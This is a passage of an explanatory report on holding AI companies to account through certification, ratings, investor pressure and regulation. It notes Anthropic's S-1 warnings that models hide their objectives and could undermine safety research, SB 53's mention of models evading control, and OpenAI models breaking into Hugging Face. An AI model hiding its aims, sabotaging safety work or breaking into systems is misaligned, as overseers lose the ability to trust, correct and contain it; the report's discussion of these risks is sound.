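ISO/IEC 42001, the standard named on Workday's certificate, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system covers. It must then assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people and society, choose controls, check whether they work and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

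ISO writes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. Before issuing one, a certification body usually reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw it.

Suppose the vendor whose software misranks children's X-rays applies for a certificate. An auditor could ask whether the vendor considered the effects on children, and object if it had not. This is more than most award judges would do. But the standard sets no maximum error rate. If the vendor recorded the problem, planned some action and had managers accept the remaining risk, it could get the certificate while the software kept making the same mistakes.

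A certificate for a vendor's management system does not certify the product. A buyer can still ask for the certificate's scope and the vendor's list of controls, which show whether the product was covered at all. The buyer would need separate test results to learn how well the software works for its own patients.

### A scheme for hospitals

The Joint Commission could make such checks more common in health care. It accredits more than 20,000 US health care organisations, and hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they meet the conditions for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In September 2025, the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI.

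The guidance's seven elements are governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two bodies presented it as a first step towards a voluntary certification. It applies to hospitals, which know their patients and can see whether a tool performs worse for them than the vendor's tests suggested. A hospital that followed the guidance might well notice that its X-ray software performed poorly on children.

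The reporting element could be the most useful for preventing harm. Hospitals would share AI safety problems confidentially, without identifying patients or themselves, so that others using the same tool could check for the same problems. Since reporting is voluntary, a low number of reports could mean that a tool is safe or that few hospitals report problems. Confidentiality encourages honest reports but leaves patients without the information they would need to hold a particular hospital to account.

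The Coalition's members include companies that sell AI to hospitals. Their technical knowledge is useful for writing guidance, but they benefit from requirements that their products already meet. For a certificate, it would matter more who chooses each hospital's assessor and who can see the findings.

### When the assessed company pays the assessor

A company that pays for its own audit can usually choose another auditor next time. The auditor therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if nobody asks for a false report. The general international standard for certification bodies treats clients' payments as a threat to impartiality. Its safeguards include barring a certification body from advising a client on the system it will certify.

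*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested a stronger remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

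For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- they assigned auditors at random;
- they paid them a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other inspectors repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, especially those that had polluted most. This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can affect actual harm as well as what auditors report. However, the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor.

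AI audits could use the same design. A shared fund could pay for the outside auditors that signatories of the 2026 accord must engage by 31 December, and a neutral body could assign them. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous, while a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney. In Gujarat a regulator could also act on an honest report by punishing plants that exceeded the limit.

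Certification bodies need checking too. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it reviewed certified websites every year, but had skipped the review in more than 1,000 cases. Visitors to those websites had no way to know that the seal was out of date. TRUSTe settled the case.

Companies do not pay for the indexes that grade them, but someone else has to. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it has less reason than a paid auditor to be generous and may have some reason to be harsh. Publishing the evidence for each grade helps because readers can then check it themselves.

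### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The institute's staff collect public evidence and survey the companies. The seven experts then grade each of the nine developers in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

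Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the numerical scores behind the top three grades, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A is worth 4.0. The Future of Life Institute also published grades by area:

| | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
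|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | B- | D |

The existential safety grade covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. The other six companies all got an F for it. The overall grades don't show how much weaker all the companies are in this area than at sharing information.

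The overall letter grades also exaggerate some differences in score and hide others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, although their scores differ by 0.27. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, which starts at 2.3, and Google DeepMind was 0.01 above the cutoff for a C. Because the seven graders each used their own weights, one grader's change of mind could have moved either company to a different grade.

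Anthropic came first, but the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and urged it to restore its promise to pause. An advertisement that mentioned only the ranking would leave out these criticisms.

Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models is partly a dispute about what safety means. Open weights let outside researchers study a model, but the developer cannot recall the model after releasing them. Companies can also improve their grades by answering the survey, which only five of the eight did for the previous edition (Fortune, 2025). A company that doesn't answer may have good practices that the graders never see, as may the companies that scored zero on the White House commitments.

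### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has a narrower scope. It gives developers one point for each yes on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, for example about their training data, computing power, risks and users. Companies can submit information and contest their scores before publication, and the researchers gather public information about those that submit nothing.

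In the third edition, published in December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 for 14 companies in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had made the test harder by changing many of the questions, and had added some less open companies.

Yes-or-no questions leave less to the graders' judgement than letter grades do, but choosing the questions still takes judgement. After the first edition in 2023, open-model developers connected with the research group EleutherAI argued that many of the questions suited companies with a commercial product. A group that releases a model and all its data for research has no customers to report on, so it could lose points for not disclosing information that did not exist.

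The transparency index also does not measure safety, since a developer could earn a point for disclosing a serious risk that it had done nothing to reduce. Anthropic ranked first in the safety index but in the middle of the transparency index, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one.

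### Research on whether recognition changes behaviour

Economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argue in *Honours versus Money* (2017) that prizes can motivate people where good work is hard to define in advance. A bonus needs a measurable target, while judges can consider someone's conduct as a whole. They also warn that awards lose value when organisers give too many.

In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Gallus randomly chose some of about 4,000 new editors on the German-language Wikipedia to receive a purely symbolic award. The following month, the share who remained active was 20% higher among winners than among similar editors who received nothing. Because the winners were chosen at random, this is good evidence that the award caused the difference. But the award went to individual volunteers for something they already enjoyed, and a company deciding whether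 to delay a product has much more to lose.

Awards can also backfire. Carly Robinson, Jana Gallus and colleagues studied more than 15,000 US school students in *The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards* (2021). Students who received a surprise award for good attendance then missed slightly more school than students who received no award. The researchers think students may have taken the award as a sign that they had attended more than their classmates or more than the school expected. By the same reasoning, a company praised for exceptional ethics might conclude that it could do less.

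The closest parallel in business is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the US government created in 1987. Applicants describe their management in detail, trained examiners visit the strongest applicants, and all applicants receive written feedback, so even a company that doesn't win can learn what to improve. The AI awards described above come with no promise of such feedback.

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found in 1997 that operating income grew much more at companies with quality awards, including the Baldrige, than at similar companies. They measured growth from six years before the first award because they treated the award as a sign that a company had managed quality well for some time. Kelly York and Cynthia Miree found in *Causation or Covariation* (2004) that Baldrige winners generally performed better than other companies before and after they won, which suggests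 that the award partly identified companies that were already successful. Winners of responsible AI awards may likewise have been more careful than other companies before they entered.

*Superstar CEOs* (2009), by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, compared chief executives who won awards from business magazines with similar ones who did not. After the award, the winners earned more and spent more time on outside activities such as writing books and sitting on other boards, while their companies did worse. The decline was largest at companies where shareholders had less power over managers. A prize for an AI executive could make it harder for a board to question that person's decisions.

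There is some better evidence for public ratings. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found that companies given poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies. The effect came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. This finding applies better to rankings than to awards, because a company that doesn't win an award isn't publicly embarrassed.

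Fairwork, a project based at the University of Oxford, scores companies on how they treat workers, including companies that use AI in the workplace. According to the University of Oxford's *Raising standards for workers in the global digital economy*, Fairwork has assessed more than 700 companies and counts over 370 resulting policy changes in workers' favour. The number is encouraging, but it is the project's own count and does not show how many companies would have made similar changes anyway.

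No study seems to have measured whether awards for responsible AI change what companies do, and none of the organisers described here has shown that its prize prevented a particular harm. Researchers could test this fairly by using the judges' scores to compare entrants that narrowly won with entrants that narrowly lost, which should be similar in other respects. They could count errors, complaints and corrections in both groups over a few years. To do this, they would need organisers to share the losers' scores and companies to reveal how often their systems fail.

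## How investors press companies, and how far it works

Shareholders own part of a company, so they can vote at its annual meeting, and the company may need more money from them later. This gives them leverage that award judges lack once they have announced the winners. At large US companies, institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers who invest other people's savings, hold many of the votes.

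### Five tools and what each can compel

| Tool | What the investor does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks | Meets managers or directors | Nothing |
| Published expectations | Writes down what it wants from every company it owns | Nothing |
| Votes on directors | Votes against a director, or for a rival candidate | A change of director, if enough others agree |
| Shareholder proposal | Puts a request to the annual meeting | A vote, but usually not the action requested |
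| Selling the shares | Leaves | Nothing directly |

Private talks can get results even though companies are free to ignore them. SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that represents investors, talked to several software companies about AI. Makinde and Lee, who work for SHARE, report in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that the talks contributed to changes at Open Text and Lightspeed Commerce, which both amended their board committees' charters to cover AI risks. Kinaxis and Cognizant strengthened their human rights commitments on AI. This is SHARE's account of its own success, but anyone can read the amended charters. The charters make the committees responsible for AI risks but don't show how well the committees handle them.

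Investors also press companies in groups. The members of one coalition on ethical AI managed more than $8.5 trillion in February 2024, according to *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra and Hong). Some companies told the coalition that it had led them to publish AI principles, or to publish them sooner. In the United States, pressing companies has become riskier for the largest investors. In February 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, suggested that an investor with a large stake might have to file much fuller disclosures if it pressed managers too hard. Many big funds changed how they talk to companies as a result, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026).

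Investors can also vote against individual directors. At many large US companies, a director who wins less than half the votes must offer to resign, but the other directors can turn the offer down. Investors can force a change if someone nominates rival candidates. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because much larger investors voted for its candidates.

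Filing a shareholder proposal takes less money and organisation. Someone who has held $2,000 of a US company's shares for three years can usually file one, and the company prints it in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting. Most AI proposals are requests for a report. Even if a majority votes for a proposal, the result is normally only advice to the board.

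An investor that sells its shares gives up its vote, and the buyer may care less about the problem. Selling hurts the company only if so many investors sell, or refuse to buy, that it becomes harder to raise money. Funds that track a stock index can't easily sell, because they have to hold the companies in the index.

### What Norway's fund expects

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of all the world's listed shares, spread over nearly 9,000 companies. In August 2023 it published its views on AI. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, write for the fund as its chief executive and its head of governance. They expect companies to:

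- make the board accountable for AI, with enough expertise for the risks the company runs;
- explain how their AI systems were designed, trained and tested;
- tell people when AI affects them, and give them a way to seek a remedy;
- manage risks to people and society as well as to the business, with extra controls on the most dangerous systems;
- have their AI systems independently verified and regularly audited.

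These expectations apply to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so in the hiring case they would cover both Workday and the employers. Unlike the White House commitments, they include a remedy for the affected person. But they have no deadlines, and the fund names no penalty for a company that doesn't meet them.

A year later Smith Ihenacho said that companies generally needed to do more, especially to build their boards' knowledge of AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2023* lists voting, risk-based divestment and ethical exclusion among the fund's tools. The fund has voted cautiously on AI. Stewart and Meng (2025), in *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, a study for the research firm Morningstar, found that it supported between 40%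 and 60% of the AI proposals it voted on, while most of the other European managers in the study supported more.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

Support for AI proposals has fallen, but the published averages differ so much that they seem contradictory. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, found that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026 (*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Stewart and Meng report an average of 30% for 15 proposals from a slightly earlier period. Groves and Henry (2025), of the PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, put support in 2025 at between 2% and 18%.

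Stewart and Meng's average is higher mainly because they count only independent shareholders, leaving out founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. Without that adjustment, their 15 proposals average about 20%. Their sample also includes Apple, Microsoft and Netflix, where no founder controls the vote and some proposals won 36% to 43%.

Groves and Henry calculate support by dividing the votes in favour by all votes for and against, including the founders' votes. They cover meetings from 1 January to 31 July 2025, which excludes a Microsoft meeting in December 2024 where 36% supported a report on the sources of AI training data. They also seem to have classed a proposal about Amazon's data centres and climate targets as environmental, since it won 20.1%, which is above the range they give for AI proposals.

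Glass Lewis's 21.4% for 2024 is the odd figure. Stewart and Meng list six AI proposals at the same three companies that year, which averaged only 14% before adjustment, and none won more than 19%. Glass Lewis includes proposals that concern AI only indirectly, so it probably averaged a different set. The decline since 2024 is therefore probably real but less steep than Glass Lewis's figures suggest.

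Two broader counts are consistent with this. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at major US companies was 7.8% in the first half of 2026, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Zepralka and colleagues found median support of about 10% in 2026.

| Count | Which AI proposals | When | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, including some only indirectly about AI | 2024, 2025, 2026 | 21.4%, 9.8%, 7.6% on average |
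| Stewart and Meng | 15 at eight US companies | December 2023 to February 2025 | 20% of all votes, 30% of independent votes |
| Groves and Henry | The PRI's database | January to July 2025 | 2% to 18% |
| Mishra | 13 that reached a vote at major US companies | First half of 2026 | 7.8% on average |
| Zepralka and colleagues | US companies | 2026 season | 0% to 26%, median about 10% |

None of the AI proposals in these counts won a majority. Groves and Henry say that 20% of the vote is often considered enough to prompt a formal response from the company, but by 2026 few AI proposals reached that level.

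This may be partly because shareholders' requests have changed. In 2024 most proposals were for reports on how a company used AI, while in 2025 more were for new board committees or other changes in how the board works. Investors tend to leave such decisions to directors. In 2026 only 3.7% of votes at Alphabet supported giving its audit committee formal responsibility for AI, and a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon won almost no support.

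The largest US asset managers also routinely vote no. Of the 15 proposals Stewart and Meng studied, BlackRock supported one, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. Fidelity, MFS and Principal each supported more than 70%. On average, the 20 US managers supported 30% of the proposals, compared with 77% for the 15 European managers. Managers that voted no usually said that the company's existing policies were good enough, or that the proposal was too specific or burdensome. Stewart and Meng found none that said AI risk did not matter to investors.

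### The film and media companies

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The following year the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, filed shareholder proposals at film and media companies. It asked them to publish a report on how they used AI, what the board did to oversee it and which ethical guidelines they followed.

The proposal won 43% at Netflix, the highest unadjusted result among the 15 votes Stewart and Meng covered, and 24% at Warner Bros. Discovery. Paramount Global also held a vote, but Stewart and Meng left it out because so few of its voting shares were in public hands.

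The AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both companies, so neither held a vote on them. In such a deal, the shareholder usually gives up the vote in return for some disclosure or a change of policy. This can bring results faster than a vote that the board may ignore. Makinde and Lee report the agreements but not what either company promised to disclose, so their readers cannot check whether the companies kept their promises.

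These proposals are unusual because the organisation behind them represented people whom AI might harm. A federation of unions can own shares and has staff who know how to file a proposal, while the applicants whom Workday's software may have rejected have no such organisation.

### When founders hold most of the votes

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares. Their founders' special shares carry ten votes each, so the founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they own less than 20% of either company's economic value. The published result of a vote is therefore a poor measure of what other shareholders want.

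If the founders vote against a proposal and everyone votes, a simple formula gives the support among the others. Let s be overall support and f the founders' share of the votes:

support among other shareholders = s / (1 − f)

In 2026 shareholders at both companies voted on a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, to assess the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI. At Meta it won 10.2% of the vote, and 0.102 / 0.392 is about 26%. The table also shows the proposals to give every share one vote.

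| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the votes | 60.8% | 52.9% |
| Everyone else's share | 39.2% | 47.1% |
| AI data proposal, overall support | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| AI data proposal, support among others | 26% | 26% |
| One share, one vote, overall support | 26.5% | 31.2% |
| One share, one vote, support among others | 68% | 66% |

About two-thirds of the votes not held by the founders of Meta and Alphabet supported ending the founders' special voting rights, but both proposals failed. Even if every other shareholder had voted yes, support would have reached only 39.2% at Meta and 47.1% at Alphabet, so no proposal can pass at either company unless the founders allow it.

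The 26% is probably too low, because some shareholders don't vote. If only 80% of the other votes at Meta were cast, the same result would mean 30% support among those cast. The published adjustments are larger. In 2024 a proposal at Meta for a report on AI and misinformation won 17% of the vote overall, and Stewart and Meng calculate that 54% of independent shareholders supported it.

A yes vote at Meta may also overstate an asset manager's support for a proposal. The manager knows the proposal will fail, so it risks little by voting for it. It might be more hesitant at a company where the proposal could pass.

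### Who decides which proposals reach the ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a US company to print a shareholder's proposal unless one of several exceptions applies, such as when the proposal concerns ordinary business. Until recently, a company that wanted to leave a proposal out would normally ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it could. The shareholder could argue back, and the staff examined both sides. If the staff agreed with the company, they told it that they would not recommend action against it.

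On 17 November 2025 the staff withdrew from most of this work for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown and the large amount of guidance already available. A company still had to give notice that it planned to exclude a proposal. If it also stated that it had a reasonable basis, the staff would rely only on the company's word and send a letter saying they did not object. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 notices in 2026, of which 158 received such a letter.

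In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals, on AI and other subjects, from its ballot. The SEC's staff agreed with Amazon on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of SEC staff review in 2026 had a significant effect. The 2026 proposals may also have been weaker, but it would have been surprising for none of the seven to reach a vote if the staff had still been reviewing Amazon's requests.

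Other companies were more cautious. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, and Meta went from two to none. Across the market, the exclusion rate did not rise much, partly because companies feared lawsuits. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) reports that a federal court made at least one company restore a proposal, and that several other shareholder suits were settled. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, so this protection helps small shareholders least.

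Mishra suggests that the change pushed more shareholders to negotiate privately instead of filing proposals. Yet companies seem less willing to make deals. In the first half of 2025, shareholders withdrew 132 of the 482 environmental and social proposals they had filed, often after an agreement. A year later they withdrew 54 of 275. Companies that expect a proposal to get 8% of the vote have little reason to offer anything for its withdrawal.

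Low votes can also end a campaign. Rule 14a-8 lets a company leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject twice in five years and the latest proposal won less than 15% of the vote. The AI data proposals at Meta and Alphabet now meet these conditions. The 15% threshold applies to the total vote, including the founders' votes, so support among other shareholders is not measured separately.

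Rule 14a-8 itself may disappear. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors asked the SEC to reverse the staff's withdrawal. Instead, the staff stopped answering exclusion requests altogether on 14 August, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the rule. State law and each company's own documents would then determine whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot.

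The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the agency's legal authority and has discouraged states from developing their own rules. Critics, including more than a dozen state treasurers, say the change would weaken shareholders and make companies less open. No US state requires boards to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. If the rule were rescinded, managers could largely decide which criticisms their shareholders vote on until states acted.

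### Companies with few or no public shareholders

A developer with no public shares has no annual meeting where a pension fund can file a proposal. Its investors have the rights they negotiated when they invested, such as a board seat. Two developers went public in 2026. xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

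Anthropic's new shareholders got very little power with their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the US public, describes four arrangements:

- A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
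- Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold shares that carry no votes.
- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

Outside investors therefore can't elect a director against the wishes of the trust and the founders. This protects Anthropic both from shareholders who want it to take more risks for profit and from those who want it to take fewer risks. The trust could press for caution, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

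The listing made Anthropic describe its risks to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern threats to the business. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline. It adds that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophe.

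Anthropic updated the filing on 2 November to say that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company about to list. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger a good deal, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with its models as ordinary business matters. Both can be right, because the disclosures are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere.

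Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. On the first day of trading the shares closed 17% above the offer price, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Some buyers may have thought the warnings were exaggerated, or that the price already reflected them. Others may have reasoned that if AI caused a global catastrophe, owning different shares would not help them.

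### Would investors discipline a company whose AI does harm?

One optimistic argument is that investors would act against harmful AI because it lowers a company's returns, they can see the harm, and they have the votes to stop it. All three premises have to hold, and each is open to a serious objection.

Harm can lower investors' returns, but often other people bear the cost. Suppose an AI product earns $100 million and does $300 million of harm to outsiders, but the victims can prove so little that the company expects to pay only $60 million. Shareholders are still $40 million better off if the company keeps selling the product.

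The biggest investors own a piece of nearly everything, which gives them a reason to oppose products that damage the wider economy. A fund with 1.5% of every listed company would gain $0.6 million from this product. If the other $240 million of harm fell on listed companies, for example through cyberattacks, the fund would lose $3.6 million and should want the product withdrawn. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho reason similarly when they say that Norway's fund would benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI. But if the harm fell on job applicants or patients, the fund would lose almost nothing, so the argument doesn't cover many of the harms that individuals suffer.

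Investors mostly see what companies publish, which tends to describe policies rather than errors. An investor in a software vendor can read its AI principles without learning how often its product rejects qualified people. Even the developer may not know how dangerous the most advanced models are. Anthropic, for example, is losing the ability to measure one danger, so it can hardly show that danger to investors.

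Still, investors don't need to detect every error themselves. They can ask for independent audits, as Norway's fund does, and a listed company faces legal penalties for misleading them about its AI. They can also learn a good deal from lawsuits and accidents, though usually after people have been hurt. This argument would be stronger if investors used their power to demand information, but most of the AI proposals they voted down were requests for it.

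Investors do not have enough votes to overrule management at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic. They do at companies without a controlling founder, but the three largest US asset managers have almost always voted with the board on AI.

Investors can influence a company without winning a vote. Open Text changed its committee's charter after private talks, and Disney and Comcast made agreements before anyone voted. Investors also have power because developers need enormous amounts of money. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and the founders' 50.1% would not cover that if investors refused to buy its shares or lend to it. To use this power, however, investors would have to turn down a company they expect to profit from, and in November they gave Anthropic more money than any company had ever raised in an initial public offering.

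## How enforceable regulation differs, and how a promise can gain legal force

Shareholders can put a request on the ballot for a developer to disclose its safety plans, though they will probably lose the vote, whereas a legislature can order the disclosure. California did so on 29 September 2025, when it enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which the Seoul signatories had voluntarily pledged to do in May 2024.

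### One duty as a pledge and as a law

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. The table compares it with the Seoul pledge on five points.

| | Seoul pledge | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The 20 companies that signed | Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before |
| Who may inspect? | Nobody, unless the company invites them | No routine inspector, but the state receives risk summaries and incident reports |
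| What does a breach cost? | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who may complain? | Anyone, but nobody has to respond | Anyone may report an incident, but only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty |
| Who may change the rule? | Each company | The legislature can change the duty, and each company can still rewrite its own framework |

**Who has the duty.** SB 53 applies even to developers that never signed a voluntary commitment, but it can miss some capable ones because of its thresholds. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers can also reach state-of-the-art performance through better data and new algorithms. A company that did this with computing power below the threshold would fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

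The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Software that wrongly rejects job applicants falls well outside this definition.

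Developers covered by the duty must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these documents. Companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. Nobody visits companies to check that they follow their frameworks. The Attorney General can demand documents if he suspects a problem, as he did when he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026.

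A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with this duty. If usable evidence has a one in five chance of emerging, as in the first case of the vendor model, the expected fine for a violation is $200,000. A developer with a model ready to sell could lose far more by delaying it. A court finding that a company broke its own safety rules would also hurt its reputation, which may well deter companies more than the fine.

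The statute protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation, and they can sue over retaliation. People outside the company can send in a report, but they can't sue the company under this law, even if the Attorney General does nothing.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework, but the company can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company can also keep voluntary promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it two months later raised no obvious question under SB 53.

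Courts can also strike down a law, a risk that pledges do not face. xAI has sued to block another California statute, which requires summaries of training data. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech, in breach of the US Constitution. Sokhansanj considers the suit worth following because other companies could raise the same arguments against future transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and have posted their summaries.

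### What SB 53 lost on the way, and its first test

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 was narrower from the start, and its sponsors cut it further to meet opponents' concerns. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cuts, which included:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, reduced to $1 million;
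- a revenue threshold of $100 million, raised to $500 million;
- whistleblower protection for contractors;
- some kinds of reportable incident that had not caused actual harm.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. However, Anthropic supported the bill.

The law's first test came within weeks, in a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law, when a year earlier critics could only have accused it of breaking its word. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how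 low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

If the case reached court, a judge could decide what the ambiguous wording meant, which nobody can do for a pledge. But a company that expects judges to read its framework closely has a reason to promise less in the next version.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. The following month Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other bars unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). As Xinhua describes them, these laws regulate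 auditors but don't restore the audit requirement that SB 53 lost.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company's public statements about itself can also create legal duties. US federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

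In December 2024, the FTC applied this to a claim about responsible AI. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software and advertised it as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to support this. In the settlement, IntelliVision agreed not to misrepresent how accurate its software was or how well it worked for different groups. It paid nothing, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

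A company that breaks a voluntary promise can be placed under a legal order, and violating that order can be very expensive. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2012 it finalised an order that barred further misrepresentations. In 2019, eight years after the accusation, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

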